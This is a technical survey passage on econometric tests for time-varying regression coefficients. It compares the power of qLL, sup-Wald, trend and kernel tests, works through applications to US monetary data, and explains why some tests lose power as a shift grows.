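Elliott and Müller prove that, for a large class of processes, knowing how a coefficient changes does not help an analyst build a more powerful test in large samples. For instance, the analyst gains no power from knowing whether the coefficient changes by a small amount every quarter or by a large amount once every few years.

The class is defined by the changes Δβ_t = β_t − β_(t−1). Elliott and Müller multiply each change by T, because they work with local alternatives, and impose these requirements:

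- The changes average zero, and their variance (strictly, a moment slightly higher than the variance) is bounded.
- Changes far apart in time are nearly independent. The technical term is mixing, and the dependence has to fade at a minimum rate.
- The changes have a stable, positive long-run variance, written Ω. With several coefficients, Ω is a matrix and every combination of coefficients must have some drift.

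They also assume that the errors e_t are independent and normal, have constant variance, and are unrelated to the path of β. The regressors may depend on past data but cannot have trends, and their distribution given the past must not depend on the coefficients.

The argument starts from the likelihood ratio. For any one process, the most powerful test compares the probability of the data under that process with their probability under constancy. When x_t = 1, this ratio is

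LR = the average, over all paths β the process can produce, of exp[ (1/σ²)·Σ ê_t·β_t − (1/(2σ²))·Σ (β_t − β̄)² ]

The first sum is large when the residuals rise and fall with the path. The second sum offsets the advantage that a path with wide swings would otherwise have. LR averages over every possible path, which usually makes it too complicated to compute or analyse directly. Earlier work on optimal tests therefore dealt with one narrowly defined process at a time.

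Elliott and Müller avoid the calculation by using a central limit theorem. The level of β at any date is the sum of many small changes, so in large samples every path in the class behaves like a Gaussian random walk with the same Ω, whatever the distribution of the individual changes. The expression inside the exponential therefore has the same limiting distribution for every path.

This is not quite enough, because LR is an average of exponentials, and a few extreme paths might dominate it. Elliott and Müller rule this out by showing that capping the exponentials at a high value does not affect the limit. The likelihood ratio for the true process then differs from the one for a Gaussian random walk by an amount that vanishes as the sample grows. They first prove this for constant coefficients and then extend it to changing ones using contiguity, which means that any event whose probability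 goes to zero when β is constant also has a probability that goes to zero when β changes by these small amounts. Two test statistics that agree in the limit in both situations have the same power.

The process that changes the parameter affects large-sample power only through Ω, the average size of the changes relative to the noise. If a coefficient changes with probability p in each period and the changes have variance Ω_p, then Ω = p·Ω_p. A change every quarter with a standard deviation of 0.2 points therefore gives the same Ω as a change in one quarter out of twenty, on average, with a standard deviation of 0.89 points. The first process drifts continuously and the second produces about five visible breaks in 100 quarters, but the best test for either one has the same large-sample power against both.

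The Gaussian random walk is the only member of the class that gives a simple formula for the average over paths, and the qLL test is derived from that formula. The formula still requires a value for Ω, which is unknown in practice. With one coefficient, Elliott and Müller calculate that fixing the drift parameter at 10 keeps power extremely close to the maximum at all the other amounts of drift they consider. With two coefficients of which only one drifts, the test loses power because it also allows for drift in the other.

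### What the theorem leaves out

The class excludes processes with a fixed number of breaks. It also excludes parameters that keep returning to a long-run average, because their rises and falls cancel, so the changes have a long-run variance of zero.

The linear ramp is also outside the class. Each of its changes equals δ/T, so their mean is not zero. Choosing the slope at random, with rises and falls equally likely, would give the changes a mean of zero, but the first change would then determine all the later ones, so the dependence between them would never fade. The "smooth transitions" that Elliott and Müller list among the processes they cover must therefore be coefficients that take several periods to settle after each of many shocks, not coefficients that trend in one direction over the whole sample.

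The theorem is consistent with the calculation above, in which a trend test clearly beats a step test against a ramp. The theorem is about knowing the process, which can generate many paths. Applied to fixed paths, it is a claim about average power, with each path weighted by how likely the process is to produce it. A test aimed at one particular path can do better against that path.

For the qLL test, the size of this advantage can be calculated. In large samples and with one coefficient, the qLL statistic with its sign reversed equals

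Σ w_j·z_j², with w_j = 100/(100 + π²j²) and j = 1, 2, 3, …

where z_j measures how strongly the residuals follow a cosine wave that completes j half-cycles over the sample. The weights are 0.91, 0.72, 0.53, 0.39 and so on, so slow waves count most. If the coefficient is constant, each z_j² averages 1 and the whole sum averages 4.5, compared with a critical value of 8.36. A ramp is almost entirely a slow wave: 98.6% of its variance lies in the first cosine. Against the 2-point ramp, this gives the qLL test a power of about 70%, compared with 82% for the trend test. The 12 points are the price of protection against paths that are not straight lines. The sup-Wald test pays about the same price.

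The theorem is also limited because it describes each process separately as the sample grows. Elliott and Müller note that the convergence is not uniform over the class. A process that breaks on average once every 200 quarters formally satisfies the condition, but in a sample of 100 quarters, a central limit theorem poorly describes a sum with zero, one or two terms.

### How close the tests are in practice

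To find out how much the excluded cases matter, Elliott and Müller compare five tests: qLL, sup-F, Nyblom, and the average and exponential tests of Andrews and Ploberger. Their hardest case for qLL is a single break, placed at 50%, 70% or 90% of the sample, or at a random date. The exponential test does best overall, but only slightly better than qLL, even though it was designed for one break and qLL was not.

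The ranking reverses for processes inside the class, where the coefficient changes repeatedly. The gaps in power still look small on a graph, but the power curves are flat in this region, for the reason given above for random walks, so it takes many more observations to make up a small difference in power. Elliott and Müller find that, except when the drift is very small, the other tests need samples 15–30% larger to match the power of the qLL test. For an analyst with 100 quarters, that is four to eight more years of data. The penalty for using a step test on a ramp is about as large, since the test misses a quarter of the signal and needs a third more data to compensate.

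These are large-sample results, so Elliott and Müller repeat the comparison in simulated samples of 100 observations. The coefficient changes every period, with 5% probability each period, or exactly once. It is the intercept in some experiments and the coefficient on a random regressor in others. When the coefficient is constant, the qLL test rejects in 5.5–6.5% of samples, the exponential test in 6–7%, and the others within one percentage point of 5%. Power is close to the large-sample predictions.

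That is reassuring about the sample size, but less so about the data, because the simulated errors are independent and normal with constant variance, and quarterly macroeconomic errors seldom are. Critics also dispute whether a theory of small changes can be safely applied to large ones. Elliott and Müller themselves caution, from the similarity of the tests, that if a one-break test has nearly the same power against many kinds of change, a rejection provides very little evidence about which kind occurred.

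### Drift in the American economy

Drift of a realistic size may still be hard to detect. *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference* (Elliott and Müller, 2008) discusses American productivity growth, which many economists think rose in the mid-1990s. In 136 quarters of data, average growth is 1.1 percentage points higher after the fourth quarter of 1995 than before. But the long-run standard deviation of quarterly growth is about 3 points, and the qLL test does not reject constancy even at the 10% level. Even if the true shift were 1.1 points, a test at the correct date, known in advance, would have only slightly better than even odds of detecting it.

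They then remark that a formal test would succeed "less than 25% of the time" in detecting the instabilities in monetary policy that some economists consider important. The figure comes from an experiment in *Drifts and Volatilities* (Cogley and Sargent, 2003) that uses drift estimated from real data.

Cogley and Sargent study US inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate through the end of 2000. They use a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on past values of all three. Each equation has two lags of each variable and an intercept, which makes seven coefficients per equation and 21 in total. Every coefficient follows a random walk, and the error variances also drift.

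The estimated changes are large in economic terms. Core inflation, the long-run level that a given date's coefficients imply, rises from about 1.5% in the early 1960s to about 8% in the late 1970s, then falls to between 2.5% and 3.5%. Inflation also becomes much more persistent in the 1970s and less so afterwards. But Ben Bernanke and Ilian Mihov tested a similar system in 1998 and could not reject constant coefficients. They used Andrews's sup-LM test, which searches over dates as the sup-Wald test does but estimates the noise from a regression that assumes no break. Cogley and Sargent applied the sup-LM test to their own data and could not reject constant coefficients either.

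To find out how informative the non-rejection was, they treated their estimated model as the truth. They drew a complete history of coefficients and error variances from the model's posterior distribution (the range of histories that are plausible given the data and their prior assumptions), generated an artificial sample from that history, and ran the tests at the 5% level. They did this 10,000 times. The coefficients drift in these samples, so every rejection is correct.

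| Test | Interest rate equation | Unemployment equation | Inflation equation | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sup-LM | 13.6% | 17.2% | 11.2% | 25.2% |
| Nyblom | 7.6% | 17.0% | 8.6% | 23.4% |
| sup-Wald | 17.3% | 26.9% | 71.1% | 29.6% |

Nyblom's test was designed for this kind of random drift, yet in two of the equations it hardly rejects more often than a test would if the coefficients were constant. "Less than 25%" fairly summarizes the rejection rates in the first two rows, but it understates most of those in the third and greatly understates the sup-Wald test's rate on the inflation equation.

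A failure to reject with the sup-LM test provides little evidence about whether the inflation equation is constant or drifting. The test does not reject in 95% of samples if the equation is constant and the test has its nominal size, and in 89% if the equation drifts as Cogley and Sargent estimate. Even prior odds would therefore shift only to about 52 to 48 in favour of constancy. Bernanke and Mihov's result is thus compatible with substantial drift, although it is not evidence of drift.

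### Why the detection rates are so low

One reason a break test can miss slow drift is that it tests many coefficients at once. Eliasz, Stock and Watson point out that a standard test loses power when it allows for change in many directions but the true change occurs in only a few. The drift in Cogley and Sargent is of this kind, with three combinations of the 21 coefficients accounting for about 95% of it. For a break at a known date, a noncentrality of 6.25 gives 71% power in a test of one coefficient, about 39% in a joint test of seven, and about 24% in a joint test of 21.

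This suggests testing only the combination that drifts most. When Cogley and Sargent did so, the detection rates were 22.0% for the sup-LM test and 8.7% for sup-Wald, both below the rates for the whole system. Tests of the central bank's interest rate rule, where a policy change might be most visible, did no better than 24.8%. Eliasz, Stock and Watson considered the case where the analyst knows that only one combination drifts but not which one. The ordinary test, which ignores this information, is still 96% as efficient as the best test that uses it when there are five coefficients, and 92% as efficient when there are 20. There is little to gain unless the analyst knows the direction of the drift, and Cogley and Sargent's results show that an estimated direction may not be good enough.

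The more basic reason is that the drift is small relative to the noise. Power is near 5% when the variance of the drift is close to zero and near 100% when it is very large, and Cogley and Sargent conclude that economically meaningful drift often falls in between. QuantEcon's *Drifts and Volatilities*, an online lecture that reproduces their study, develops a deeper explanation that they mention only briefly. Frequent observations over a short period are enough to estimate how volatile a series is, but estimating the direction in which it tends to move requires a long span of data. Changes in error variance are therefore much easier to detect than changes in coefficients, which fits the earlier finding that American error variances had shifted while the coefficients appeared constant.

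The detection rates depend on how much drift the model contains, which is uncertain. Cogley and Sargent chose a prior that favours little drift. In a QuantEcon lecture that re-estimates the model with the same data, the drift is larger and core inflation peaks at almost 12% instead of about 8%. The lecture does not repeat the power experiment, but more drift would normally make detection easier, at least for a test whose power rises steadily with the size of the change.

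The sup-Wald test's detection rate for the inflation equation is 71.1%, 60 percentage points higher than the sup-LM test's, although the two tests are nearly equivalent for small changes. Either the sup-Wald test rejects too often in data like these, whether or not the coefficients change, or the drift is too large for the theory of small changes to apply. Which explanation is right matters because the same test rejects constancy in the actual inflation data at the 1% level. Cogley and Sargent checked the size of Andrews's test by simulation, but they were testing whether distorted size could explain the failure to reject, rather than whether the test rejects too often.

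Kim and Yamamoto (2013), in *Time Instability of the U.S. Monetary System*, provide a better check for over-rejection. They extend the data to 2010 and compute critical values from artificial samples with constant coefficients and changing error variances. These stricter critical values weaken the sup-Wald results for unemployment and the interest rate, but the test still rejects at the 1% level for inflation. They halve the estimated lag coefficients to keep the artificial economy from exploding, which may make the artificial data less persistent than the real data, but they report that the critical values are not very sensitive to this. Over-rejection therefore seems unlikely to account for the inflation result.

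Kim and Yamamoto also run tests that Cogley and Sargent did not use. When they test all seven coefficients of an equation together, using the simulated critical values, the qLL and UDmax tests reject constancy at the 5% level or better in all three equations, while the sup-LM test rejects it in none. Nobody knows the true coefficients of the American economy, so these rejections do not measure power as the artificial samples do. But they make it hard to attribute the earlier non-rejections entirely to a weak signal, because other tests found change in much the same data.

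## Tests built for smooth change, and how much they gain

When a coefficient changes along a straight ramp, a single-break test misses a quarter of the signal, so a test designed for gradual change can gain at most that quarter. It may gain more on less regular paths. Most tests for smooth change add terms to the regression that let the coefficient follow a curve, then check whether those terms matter. A more ambitious approach is to estimate the coefficient's whole path and measure how far it departs from a constant.

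### A trend in the coefficient

The simplest term to add is the regressor multiplied by time. Carrasco (2004), in *Chi-square Tests for Parameter Stability*, arrives at it from a model with one break. If the coefficient jumps at an unknown date, the extra regressor is x_t multiplied by a step that equals 0 before the break and 1 after it. Averaging this step over all possible break dates gives t/T, because at date t a share t/T of the possible dates has passed. Carrasco therefore tests c = 0 in

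y_t = x_t'β + (t/T)·x_t'c + e_t

The analyst fits only the regression with constant coefficients, sums (t/T)·x_t·ê_t over the sample, and divides the square of this sum by the sum's estimated variance. The test does not search over break dates, so it needs no trimming, and its statistic has an ordinary chi-squared distribution in large samples if the coefficients are constant. For one coefficient, the 5% critical value is 3.84, compared with 8.85 for the sup-Wald test.

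In terms of the partial sums m(λ), the statistic for one coefficient is 12 times the square of their average. Mean-W and Nyblom's test square the partial sums first and average afterwards. The order matters because positive and negative partial sums cancel in an average, but their squares do not. If the mean of a series follows a path g, the trend test's noncentrality is

12·T·A²/σ², where A = the integral of g(s)·(s − ½) from s = 0 to s = 1

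For a single break a fraction π of the way through the sample, this equals 3π(1 − π) of the available signal, which falls from 75% when the break is at the midpoint to 38% when it is 85% of the way through.

Suppose the path is symmetric about the middle of the sample, so that g(½ + u) = g(½ − u) for every u. The factor s − ½ equals u at one of these two dates and −u at the other, so each pair's contributions to A cancel and A is zero. A symmetric change is therefore uncorrelated with t/T, and the trend test's large-sample power against it is 5%, the test's size.

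Carrasco's own example of this failure is a coefficient that moves to a second level and later returns to the first. In the earlier example, where average inflation is 1 point lower in the middle third of the sample, the best one-break comparison gives a weak signal and the trend test gives none.

### Smooth transitions and waves

A policy change that takes some years to work through looks more like an S-shaped curve than a straight line. Lin and Terasvirta (1994), in *Testing the Constancy of Regression Parameters Against Continuous Structural-Change*, take a parameterised smooth transition as the alternative. Its simplest form is

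β_t = β + δ·G(t/T), with G(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(s − c)))

Here c is the midpoint of the transition and γ is its speed. The change is a sudden break when γ is very large and almost a ramp when γ is small. As with an unknown break date, the difficulty is that c is not defined if the coefficient is constant.

The solution is to replace G by its Taylor approximation near γ = 0, which is ½ + γ(s − c)/4. The coefficient then becomes linear in time, and the term to add is x_t·t/T, as in Carrasco's test. The two tests are then practically the same and miss the same kinds of change. A more flexible transition, which can reverse direction, adds terms in (t/T)² and (t/T)³. Lin and Terasvirta compared the power of their tests in small samples with that of others, such as the CUSUM test, which tracks cumulative sums of forecast errors, and found the power of their own tests very satisfactory.

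The "Trig-test" of Becker, Enders and Hurn (2004), in *A general test for time dependence in parameters*, uses waves instead of powers. With a single frequency, the coefficient follows

β_t = β + a·sin(2πkt/T) + b·cos(2πkt/T)

where k is the number of full cycles over the sample, and the test is whether a and b are both zero. If the analyst fixes k in advance, an ordinary chi-squared critical value applies. Choosing the k that fits best requires a higher one, for the same reason as searching for a break date does.

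Becker and colleagues report correct size and excellent power against both structural breaks and random parameter variation. In American data, they detect a rise in inflation that lasted from the early 1970s into the early 1980s. A rise followed by a return is close to the shape that one full wave fits best. An earlier version, *Testing for Time Dependence in Parameters*, notes that the test is not especially good at detecting nonlinearity in the variables. This can be useful because a rejection is then clearer evidence of change over time.

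The choice of terms can affect power a great deal. The table below gives large-sample power at 5% size for the earlier 2-point ramp and for a path on which inflation follows one full cosine wave, rising 2 points by mid-sample and then returning to its old level. The sample size and noise are the same as before.

| Terms added | Critical value | Ramp | Rise and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 3.84 | 82% | 5% |
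| t and t² | 5.99 | 74% | 87% |
| t, t² and t³ | 7.81 | 67% | 82% |
| Sine and cosine, one full cycle | 5.99 | 51% | 90% |

The test with three powers of time has slightly less power against the ramp than the sup-Wald test, which has roughly 70%. The sine and cosine do worst on the ramp because a full wave ends at the level where it began, so it captures only 61% of the variance of a path that doesn't return. A test that includes only the one-cycle wave would not detect a coefficient that completes three full cycles. Every test with a fixed, finite list of terms misses some paths in this way. Adding terms lets the test detect some of them but raises the critical value.

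### Estimating the whole path

Chen and Hong (2012), in *Testing for Smooth Structural Changes in Time Series Models via Nonparametric Regression*, avoid choosing a curve. Their test has five steps:

1. Choose a bandwidth h, the share of the sample to use on each side of a date. Their default is h = T^(−1/5)/√12, which is 0.115 when T = 100, or about 11 quarters on each side.
2. At each date, fit the regression to the observations inside that window, letting the coefficients follow a straight line within it. A weighting function called a kernel can give less weight to distant observations. Near the ends of the sample, mirror the data to fill the window.
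3. Fit one regression with constant coefficients to the whole sample.
4. Average the squared difference between the two sets of fitted values.
5. Subtract the average that would arise under constancy, and divide by its standard deviation. In large samples the result is standard normal if the coefficients are constant, and large positive values reject.

The normal approximation is rough in small samples, so Chen and Hong recommend a bootstrap. The analyst generates artificial samples from the constant fit, with randomly rescaled residuals from the local fit as errors, and repeats the test on each.

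In theory, the kernel test detects any smooth path and any finite number of breaks if it has enough data, but its rate of detection is slower than that of break tests. Andrews's and Bai and Perron's tests can detect smooth changes of order T^(−1/2), whereas the kernel test requires changes of order T^(−1/2)·h^(−1/4), or T^(−9/20) with the default bandwidth. Quadrupling the sample halves the smallest change that a break test can detect, but divides the smallest change the kernel test can detect by only 1.87. Chen and Hong accept that the break tests could therefore be more powerful against smooth change. In theory, their own test is more powerful against large changes that occupy a shrinking share of the sample.

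That ranking arises because the window becomes a smaller share of the sample as the sample grows, so the test responds to ever faster movements. A smooth path contains few fast movements, so they add mostly noise to the statistic.

For a regression on a constant, the kernel test can be written in the same way as the qLL test, as a weighted sum of the z_j² that measure how strongly the residuals follow a cosine with j half-cycles. With equal weights inside the window, the weight on z_j² is [sin(πjh)/(πjh)]². Here are the weights for 100 observations and the default bandwidth:

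| Half-cycles over the sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| qLL test | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The kernel test is designed for a parameter that changes as a smooth function of time, and the qLL test for one that follows a random walk, but they are nearly the same test at this sample size. If each has correct size, both have about 70% power against the 2-point ramp. Against the rise and return, the kernel test has about 84% power and the qLL test about 83%.

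### The trend test against break tests

Carrasco's simulations use the case most favorable to the trend test. The series depends on its own previous value, and the coefficient on that value rises linearly from 0.1 to 0.9 over the sample. The errors follow a GARCH process, in which the variance depends on the size of recent errors. All four tests in the table correct for this. The "published" columns use critical values from large-sample theory. The "corrected" columns use critical values from simulated samples with a constant coefficient, so that every test has a true size of 5%.

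| Test | T = 60, published | T = 60, corrected | T = 100, published | T = 100, corrected | T = 200, published | T = 200, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 25% | 26% | 46% | 42% | 78% | 69% |
| sup-LM | 6% | 14% | 14% | 37% | 49% | 61% |
| Average LM | 10% | 26% | 25% | 46% | 60% | 67% |
| Exponential LM | 11% | 18% | 26% | 41% | 62% | 68% |

With published critical values and 100 observations, the trend test detects the drift more than three times as often as the sup-LM test. Most of that advantage disappears when both tests are adjusted to have the same size, because the unadjusted sup-LM test rejects far too rarely when the coefficient is constant, which also lowers its power.

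Carrasco concludes that the trend test does better than the other three both before and after the correction. Its leads of 5 to 13 points over the sup-LM test support this and are broadly what large-sample theory predicts. However, the results do not show that it does better than the average test, since the two are level at 60 observations, the average test leads by 4 points at 100, and the trend test's 2-point lead at 200 is small enough to be chance.

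The trend test assumes gradual change, but it loses little when the change is abrupt. If the coefficient jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at mid-sample, its corrected power with 100 observations is 68%, against 70% for the sup-LM test and 78% for the average test. All four tests detect the jump much more often than the ramp, so the shape of the change affects power much more than the choice among these tests.

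### The kernel test against break tests

Chen and Hong tried a wider range of paths in a regression with an intercept and one explanatory variable, where both coefficients change. The table shows power with 100 observations and cut-offs that give each test 5% size. It uses the versions of the tests that allow for unequal error variances, and "trend" is the simplest form of Lin and Terasvirta's test.

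| Change in the coefficients | Kernel | Trend | sup-LM | UDmax | qLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting break, at 30% of the sample | 42% | 40% | 43% | 39% | 38% |
| Three temporary shifts, each a tenth of the sample | 31% | 5% | 12% | 18% | 22% |
| One temporary shift, the middle fifth | 32% | 6% | 13% | 24% | 22% |
| Smooth fall to mid-sample, then a return | 44% | 7% | 22% | 26% | 42% |
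| Random walk | 62% | 56% | 56% | 52% | 61% |

The five tests have almost the same power against one lasting break. They differ much more when the coefficients change and then return to their earlier values. The smooth path in the fourth row is symmetric, so the trend test cannot detect it, and the best single break captures only about 30% of its variance. The sup-LM test has 60% power with 250 observations, which suggests it would need about 190 to match the kernel test's power with 100.

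In Chen and Hong's results, the qLL test does about as well as the kernel test on the smooth path, at 42% against 44% with 100 observations and 89% against 88% with 250. They nevertheless write in their summary that their tests outperform all others at detecting smooth change. The kernel test leads qLL more clearly against temporary shifts, by 9 or 10 points, but the lead falls to 1 point or less without the correction for unequal error variances. That correction weakens the qLL test in small samples but hardly affects the kernel test.

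These results are consistent with Elliott and Müller's theorem. In the random-walk row, the kernel and qLL tests perform equally well, and the sup-LM test scores 6 points lower. The sup-LM and trend tests fail badly on fixed paths that reverse, but the theorem does not cover such paths. A test for smooth change can gain little over a good test for persistent change of unspecified form.

Some of the gains reported elsewhere come from distorted size. In one of Chen and Hong's designs, the coefficients are constant but the error variance rises with the square of the explanatory variable. With 100 observations and published critical values, among the versions meant to allow for unequal variances, UDmax wrongly rejects in 26% of samples, the kernel test in 12%, qLL in 6% and sup-LM in 1%. The bootstrap lowers the kernel test's rate to 6%. The versions that ignore unequal variances are much worse,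 and more data does not help. That version of qLL rejects in 45% of samples with 100 observations and 51% with 500. Comparing raw rejection rates in such data would mostly rank the tests by how distorted their size is.

Chen and Hong's study of stock returns suggests how much the choice of test matters in practice. They test whether fourteen financial and economic variables, one at a time, have a stable relation with the monthly return on the S&P 500 index over Treasury bills. For 1976 to 2005, using bootstrap critical values, the kernel and qLL tests reject stability at the 5% level for the same ten variables. UDmax also rejects for ten, nine of them the same. The tests disagree more when several predictors enter together. With the dividend–price ratio and the Treasury bill rate in one equation, the p-values are 0.006 for the kernel test, 0.034 for UDmax and 0.176 for qLL. No one can know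 which result is right, but an analyst who tests several coefficients at once has more reason to run more than one test.

### Kernel tests since 2024

Recent work mostly extends the kernel comparison to more complicated models. Li, Zhou and Hong (2024), in *Estimating and testing for smooth structural changes in moment condition models*, apply it to models defined by a set of average conditions instead of a regression equation. *Testing for Smooth Structural Change in Cointegrated Systems* applies it to long-run relations between trending variables, and compares an unrestricted local fit after a policy intervention with a fit that keeps the relations estimated before the intervention.

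The largest theoretical gain comes from using many series at once. Peng, Su and Yan (2024), in *A Robust Residual-Based Test for Structural Changes in Factor Models*, study N series that depend on a few common factors, and test whether each series' sensitivity to the factors is constant over T periods. They fit the constant model and check whether the residuals at nearby dates still move together. Their test can detect changes of order (NT)^(−1/2)·h^(−1/4), where h is the bandwidth, whereas several tests for abrupt breaks in such models use only the time dimension and can detect changes only down to order T^(−1/2). With 100 series, the detectable change is about a tenth as large, apart from the bandwidth factor. This gain comes from pooling the series, and would also be available against a sudden break. However, the test can miss opposite changes in different series, because its statistic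 depends only on residuals summed across series, where such changes can cancel.

A kernel test can also indicate when a coefficient was moving. At each date, Hu and colleagues divide the slope of the line fitted within the window by its standard error and use the result as a separate test. Together, these tests give a record of stable and unstable periods. They expect this approach to be less powerful than a test that compares the fit of the two models over the whole sample, because slopes are harder to estimate than levels.

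All these tests require a bandwidth, and the usual choice assumes a smooth path. *Estimating Time-Varying Parameters of Various Smoothness in Linear Models via Kernel Regression* (Nishi, 2026) shows that a bandwidth proportional to T^(−1/5) is valid for estimating sufficiently smooth paths, but that a random walk requires one proportional to T^(−1/2). When the sample quadruples, the number of observations in the window should therefore double for a random walk, whereas the usual rate would triple it. In an application to stock pricing, Nishi's data-driven method does not select the usual rate. An unsuitable bandwidth probably does less harm to a test than to an estimate, because on average 76% of a random walk's variation lies in its two slowest cosine waves, which the default window largely preserves.

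## Why power can fall as the change gets larger

Most of the power calculations so far assume that the analyst knows how noisy the data are, and in them a larger change is always easier to detect. When the analyst has to estimate the noise from the same data, some tests can have non-monotonic power. Once the change passes a certain size, these tests detect it less often as it grows, and may eventually miss it almost every time. *Sources of nonmonotonic power when testing for a shift in mean* (Vogelsang, 1998) examined this problem across a wide variety of tests. When the errors are correlated, the problem comes from the estimate of the long-run variance.

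### How a shift passes for noise

The qLL, Nyblom and sup-LM tests use residuals from a regression with constant coefficients. If average inflation falls by δ at the midpoint of the sample, these residuals are centred δ/2 above zero in the first half and δ/2 below it in the second. Neighbouring residuals then tend to have the same sign, even if the noise is independent across quarters.

The autocovariance at lag j is the average product of residuals j periods apart. Suppose the mean shifts by δ a fraction π of the way through the sample. Kejriwal (2009), in *Tests for a mean shift with good size and monotonic power*, shows that this adds about π(1 − π)δ² to the autocovariance at every lag that is short relative to the sample. If the shift is at the midpoint, it adds about δ²/4.

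An estimate of the long-run variance adds up these autocovariances, with weights that decline to zero at a maximum lag m, called the bandwidth. The shift therefore enters the sum many times over. It also affects m itself, because software usually chooses m from the residuals. With linearly declining weights, a popular formula from Andrews is

m = 1.1447·(4ρ²T/(1 − ρ²)²)^(1/3)

where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring residuals. A larger shift raises ρ, a higher ρ brings in more lags, and each extra lag adds more of the shift to the estimate.

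The table applies these formulas to 100 quarters of inflation with independent noise of 2 points, ignoring sampling error. It shows the qLL statistic with its sign reversed, so the test rejects when the statistic exceeds 8.36.

| Fall in average inflation | Apparent correlation ρ | Bandwidth, in quarters | Estimated long-run variance, relative to the true one | qLL, true variance | qLL, estimated variance |
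|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.06 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| 2 points | 0.20 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 24.5 | 14.3 |
| 4 points | 0.49 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 84.5 | 12.2 |
| 8 points | 0.78 | 13.5 | 48 | 325 | 6.8 |
| 16 points | 0.92 | 28 | 326 | 1,285 | 3.9 |

The test typically rejects after a fall of 2 or 4 points but not after one of 8 or 16. For a large shift δ, 1 − ρ² is roughly proportional to 1/δ², so the bandwidth grows like δ^(4/3) and the estimated variance like δ^(10/3). The numerator grows only like δ², so the statistic eventually shrinks like δ^(−4/3). More data help, because for a given shift the statistic grows with the sample size T like T^(2/3). With 200 quarters, the statistic for the 8-point fall is about 9.9, which is enough to reject.

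Gradual change reduces power in the same way, but the total change has to be larger. A ramp adds δ²/12 to the autocovariances, while an abrupt mid-sample break of the same size adds δ²/4. The qLL statistic is about 12.3 for an 8-point ramp and 6.7 for a 16-point ramp, so the test would typically detect the smaller ramp and miss the larger one.

*Spectral Density Bandwidth Choice* (Crainiceanu and Vogelsang, 2001) identifies the automatic bandwidth as an important source of the problem and shows that power is monotonic under some fixed bandwidths. If the bandwidth m stays fixed, the estimated variance grows like δ², at the same rate as the signal, so the statistic levels off instead of falling. In the inflation example, it levels off at about 20 when m is 4, but at about 7.6 when m is 12, which is too low to reject. A fixed bandwidth therefore has to be short, but a short one is unsafe if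 the noise really is persistent.

### How a lagged dependent variable absorbs the shift

Many analysts add the previous value of the series to the regression to avoid estimating a long-run variance. If this removes the correlation from the errors, the ordinary variance is sufficient. But a large shift can still cause the same loss of power for a different reason.

Suppose average inflation shifts by δ at the midpoint and the noise is independent, so last quarter's inflation has no real effect on this quarter's. In a regression with constant coefficients, last quarter's inflation is nevertheless a good predictor, because it reveals whether inflation is in its high or its low period. Its estimated coefficient is

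a = (δ²/4)/(σ² + δ²/4)

and the shift that remains in the residuals is only (1 − a)·δ. This remainder is largest when δ is twice the standard deviation of the noise, and then declines.

| Fall in average inflation | Coefficient on last quarter's inflation | Shift left in the residuals | qLL, sign reversed | Wald statistic at the true date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.20 | 1.6 points | 13.1 | 20 |
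| 4 points | 0.50 | 2.0 points | 14.1 | 50 |
| 8 points | 0.80 | 1.6 points | 7.2 | 80 |
| 16 points | 0.94 | 0.9 points | 2.3 | 94 |

The Wald statistic keeps rising because it compares this regression with one that allows the intercept to break. When the intercept breaks at the right date, last quarter's inflation adds no explanatory power and its coefficient returns to zero. In this example the statistic is approximately a·T, which rises toward 100 as the change gets larger.

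### Perron and Yamamoto's simulations

Perron and Yamamoto measured how much power the tests lose in samples of 100 observations, with 3,000 replications. The true errors are independent, and the regression has one explanatory variable, with a mean of 5. The non-zero mean matters because it makes a change in the coefficient move the level of the series too. They let the coefficient change in four ways:

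- a random walk
- a fixed break at mid-sample
- a break of random size at a random date
- a break of random size every 20 observations

Each test was run in three versions. The static version assumes uncorrelated errors, the robust version corrects for possible correlation, and the dynamic version adds the lagged dependent variable.

All the tests do well in the static version. The qLL test has the highest power against very small changes, except in the fixed-break design, where sup-Wald is slightly ahead. The differences are minor and disappear as the changes grow. This agrees with Elliott and Müller's simulations, which also used independent errors. When the variance estimate includes no autocovariances, a large shift can make the qLL statistic level off but not fall. In the inflation example, it levels off at about 80.

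In the robust version, the power of the qLL and Nyblom tests rises at first and then drops quickly, in some cases to zero. The power of sup-Wald does not fall, and UDmax performs best overall. The dynamic version gives similar results.

The static version was the right one to use because the errors were independent, but Perron and Yamamoto point out that an analyst wouldn't know this. A break makes the residuals look correlated, so a careful analyst who checks them will conclude that a correction is necessary. Perron and Yamamoto simulated this procedure, using the robust qLL test whenever a preliminary test found correlation and the static one otherwise. Power again rose and then fell quickly. Their argument is convincing, since few economists would assume uncorrelated errors after a diagnostic test had found correlation.

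### Two series with large shifts

The US real interest rate seems to be an example. Perron and Yamamoto measure it as the three-month Treasury bill rate minus consumer price inflation, from the first quarter of 1961 to the third quarter of 1986. Earlier studies found that its average shifted by 0.95 points in 1966, 2.67 points in 1972 and 7.44 points in 1980. The residuals around a single average have a serial correlation of 0.628, so an analyst would correct for it. The corrected qLL statistic is −6.51, which does not reject constancy even at the 10% level, but the sup-Wald statistic of 74.50 and the UDmax statistic of 56.53 are both highly significant.

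The second series shows the effect of a lagged dependent variable. In a euro-area Phillips curve for 1970 to 2005, inflation depends on its previous value and on the output gap, which measures how far output is from its normal level. For a change in the intercept, the qLL statistic is −5.255, again not significant at 10%, while the sup-Wald statistic is 129.31. By Perron and Yamamoto's formula, a sup-Wald value that high means a single break in the intercept removes nearly half of the squared residuals. When they added further lags and tested the coefficient on the output gap, where the change was modest, both tests rejected stability at 5%, with a qLL statistic of −14.192 and a sup-Wald statistic of 10.57.

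The qLL test can still reject constancy in regressions with lags, as it did in all three of Kim and Yamamoto's equations for the American economy. It fails only when the change is large relative to the noise and the lagged values can imitate it.

A high sup-Wald statistic might also come from a test that rejects too often. Kejriwal's simulations show that this problem can be serious. They use a constant mean, 120 observations and errors that each depend on the previous one. The rejection rate should be 5%.

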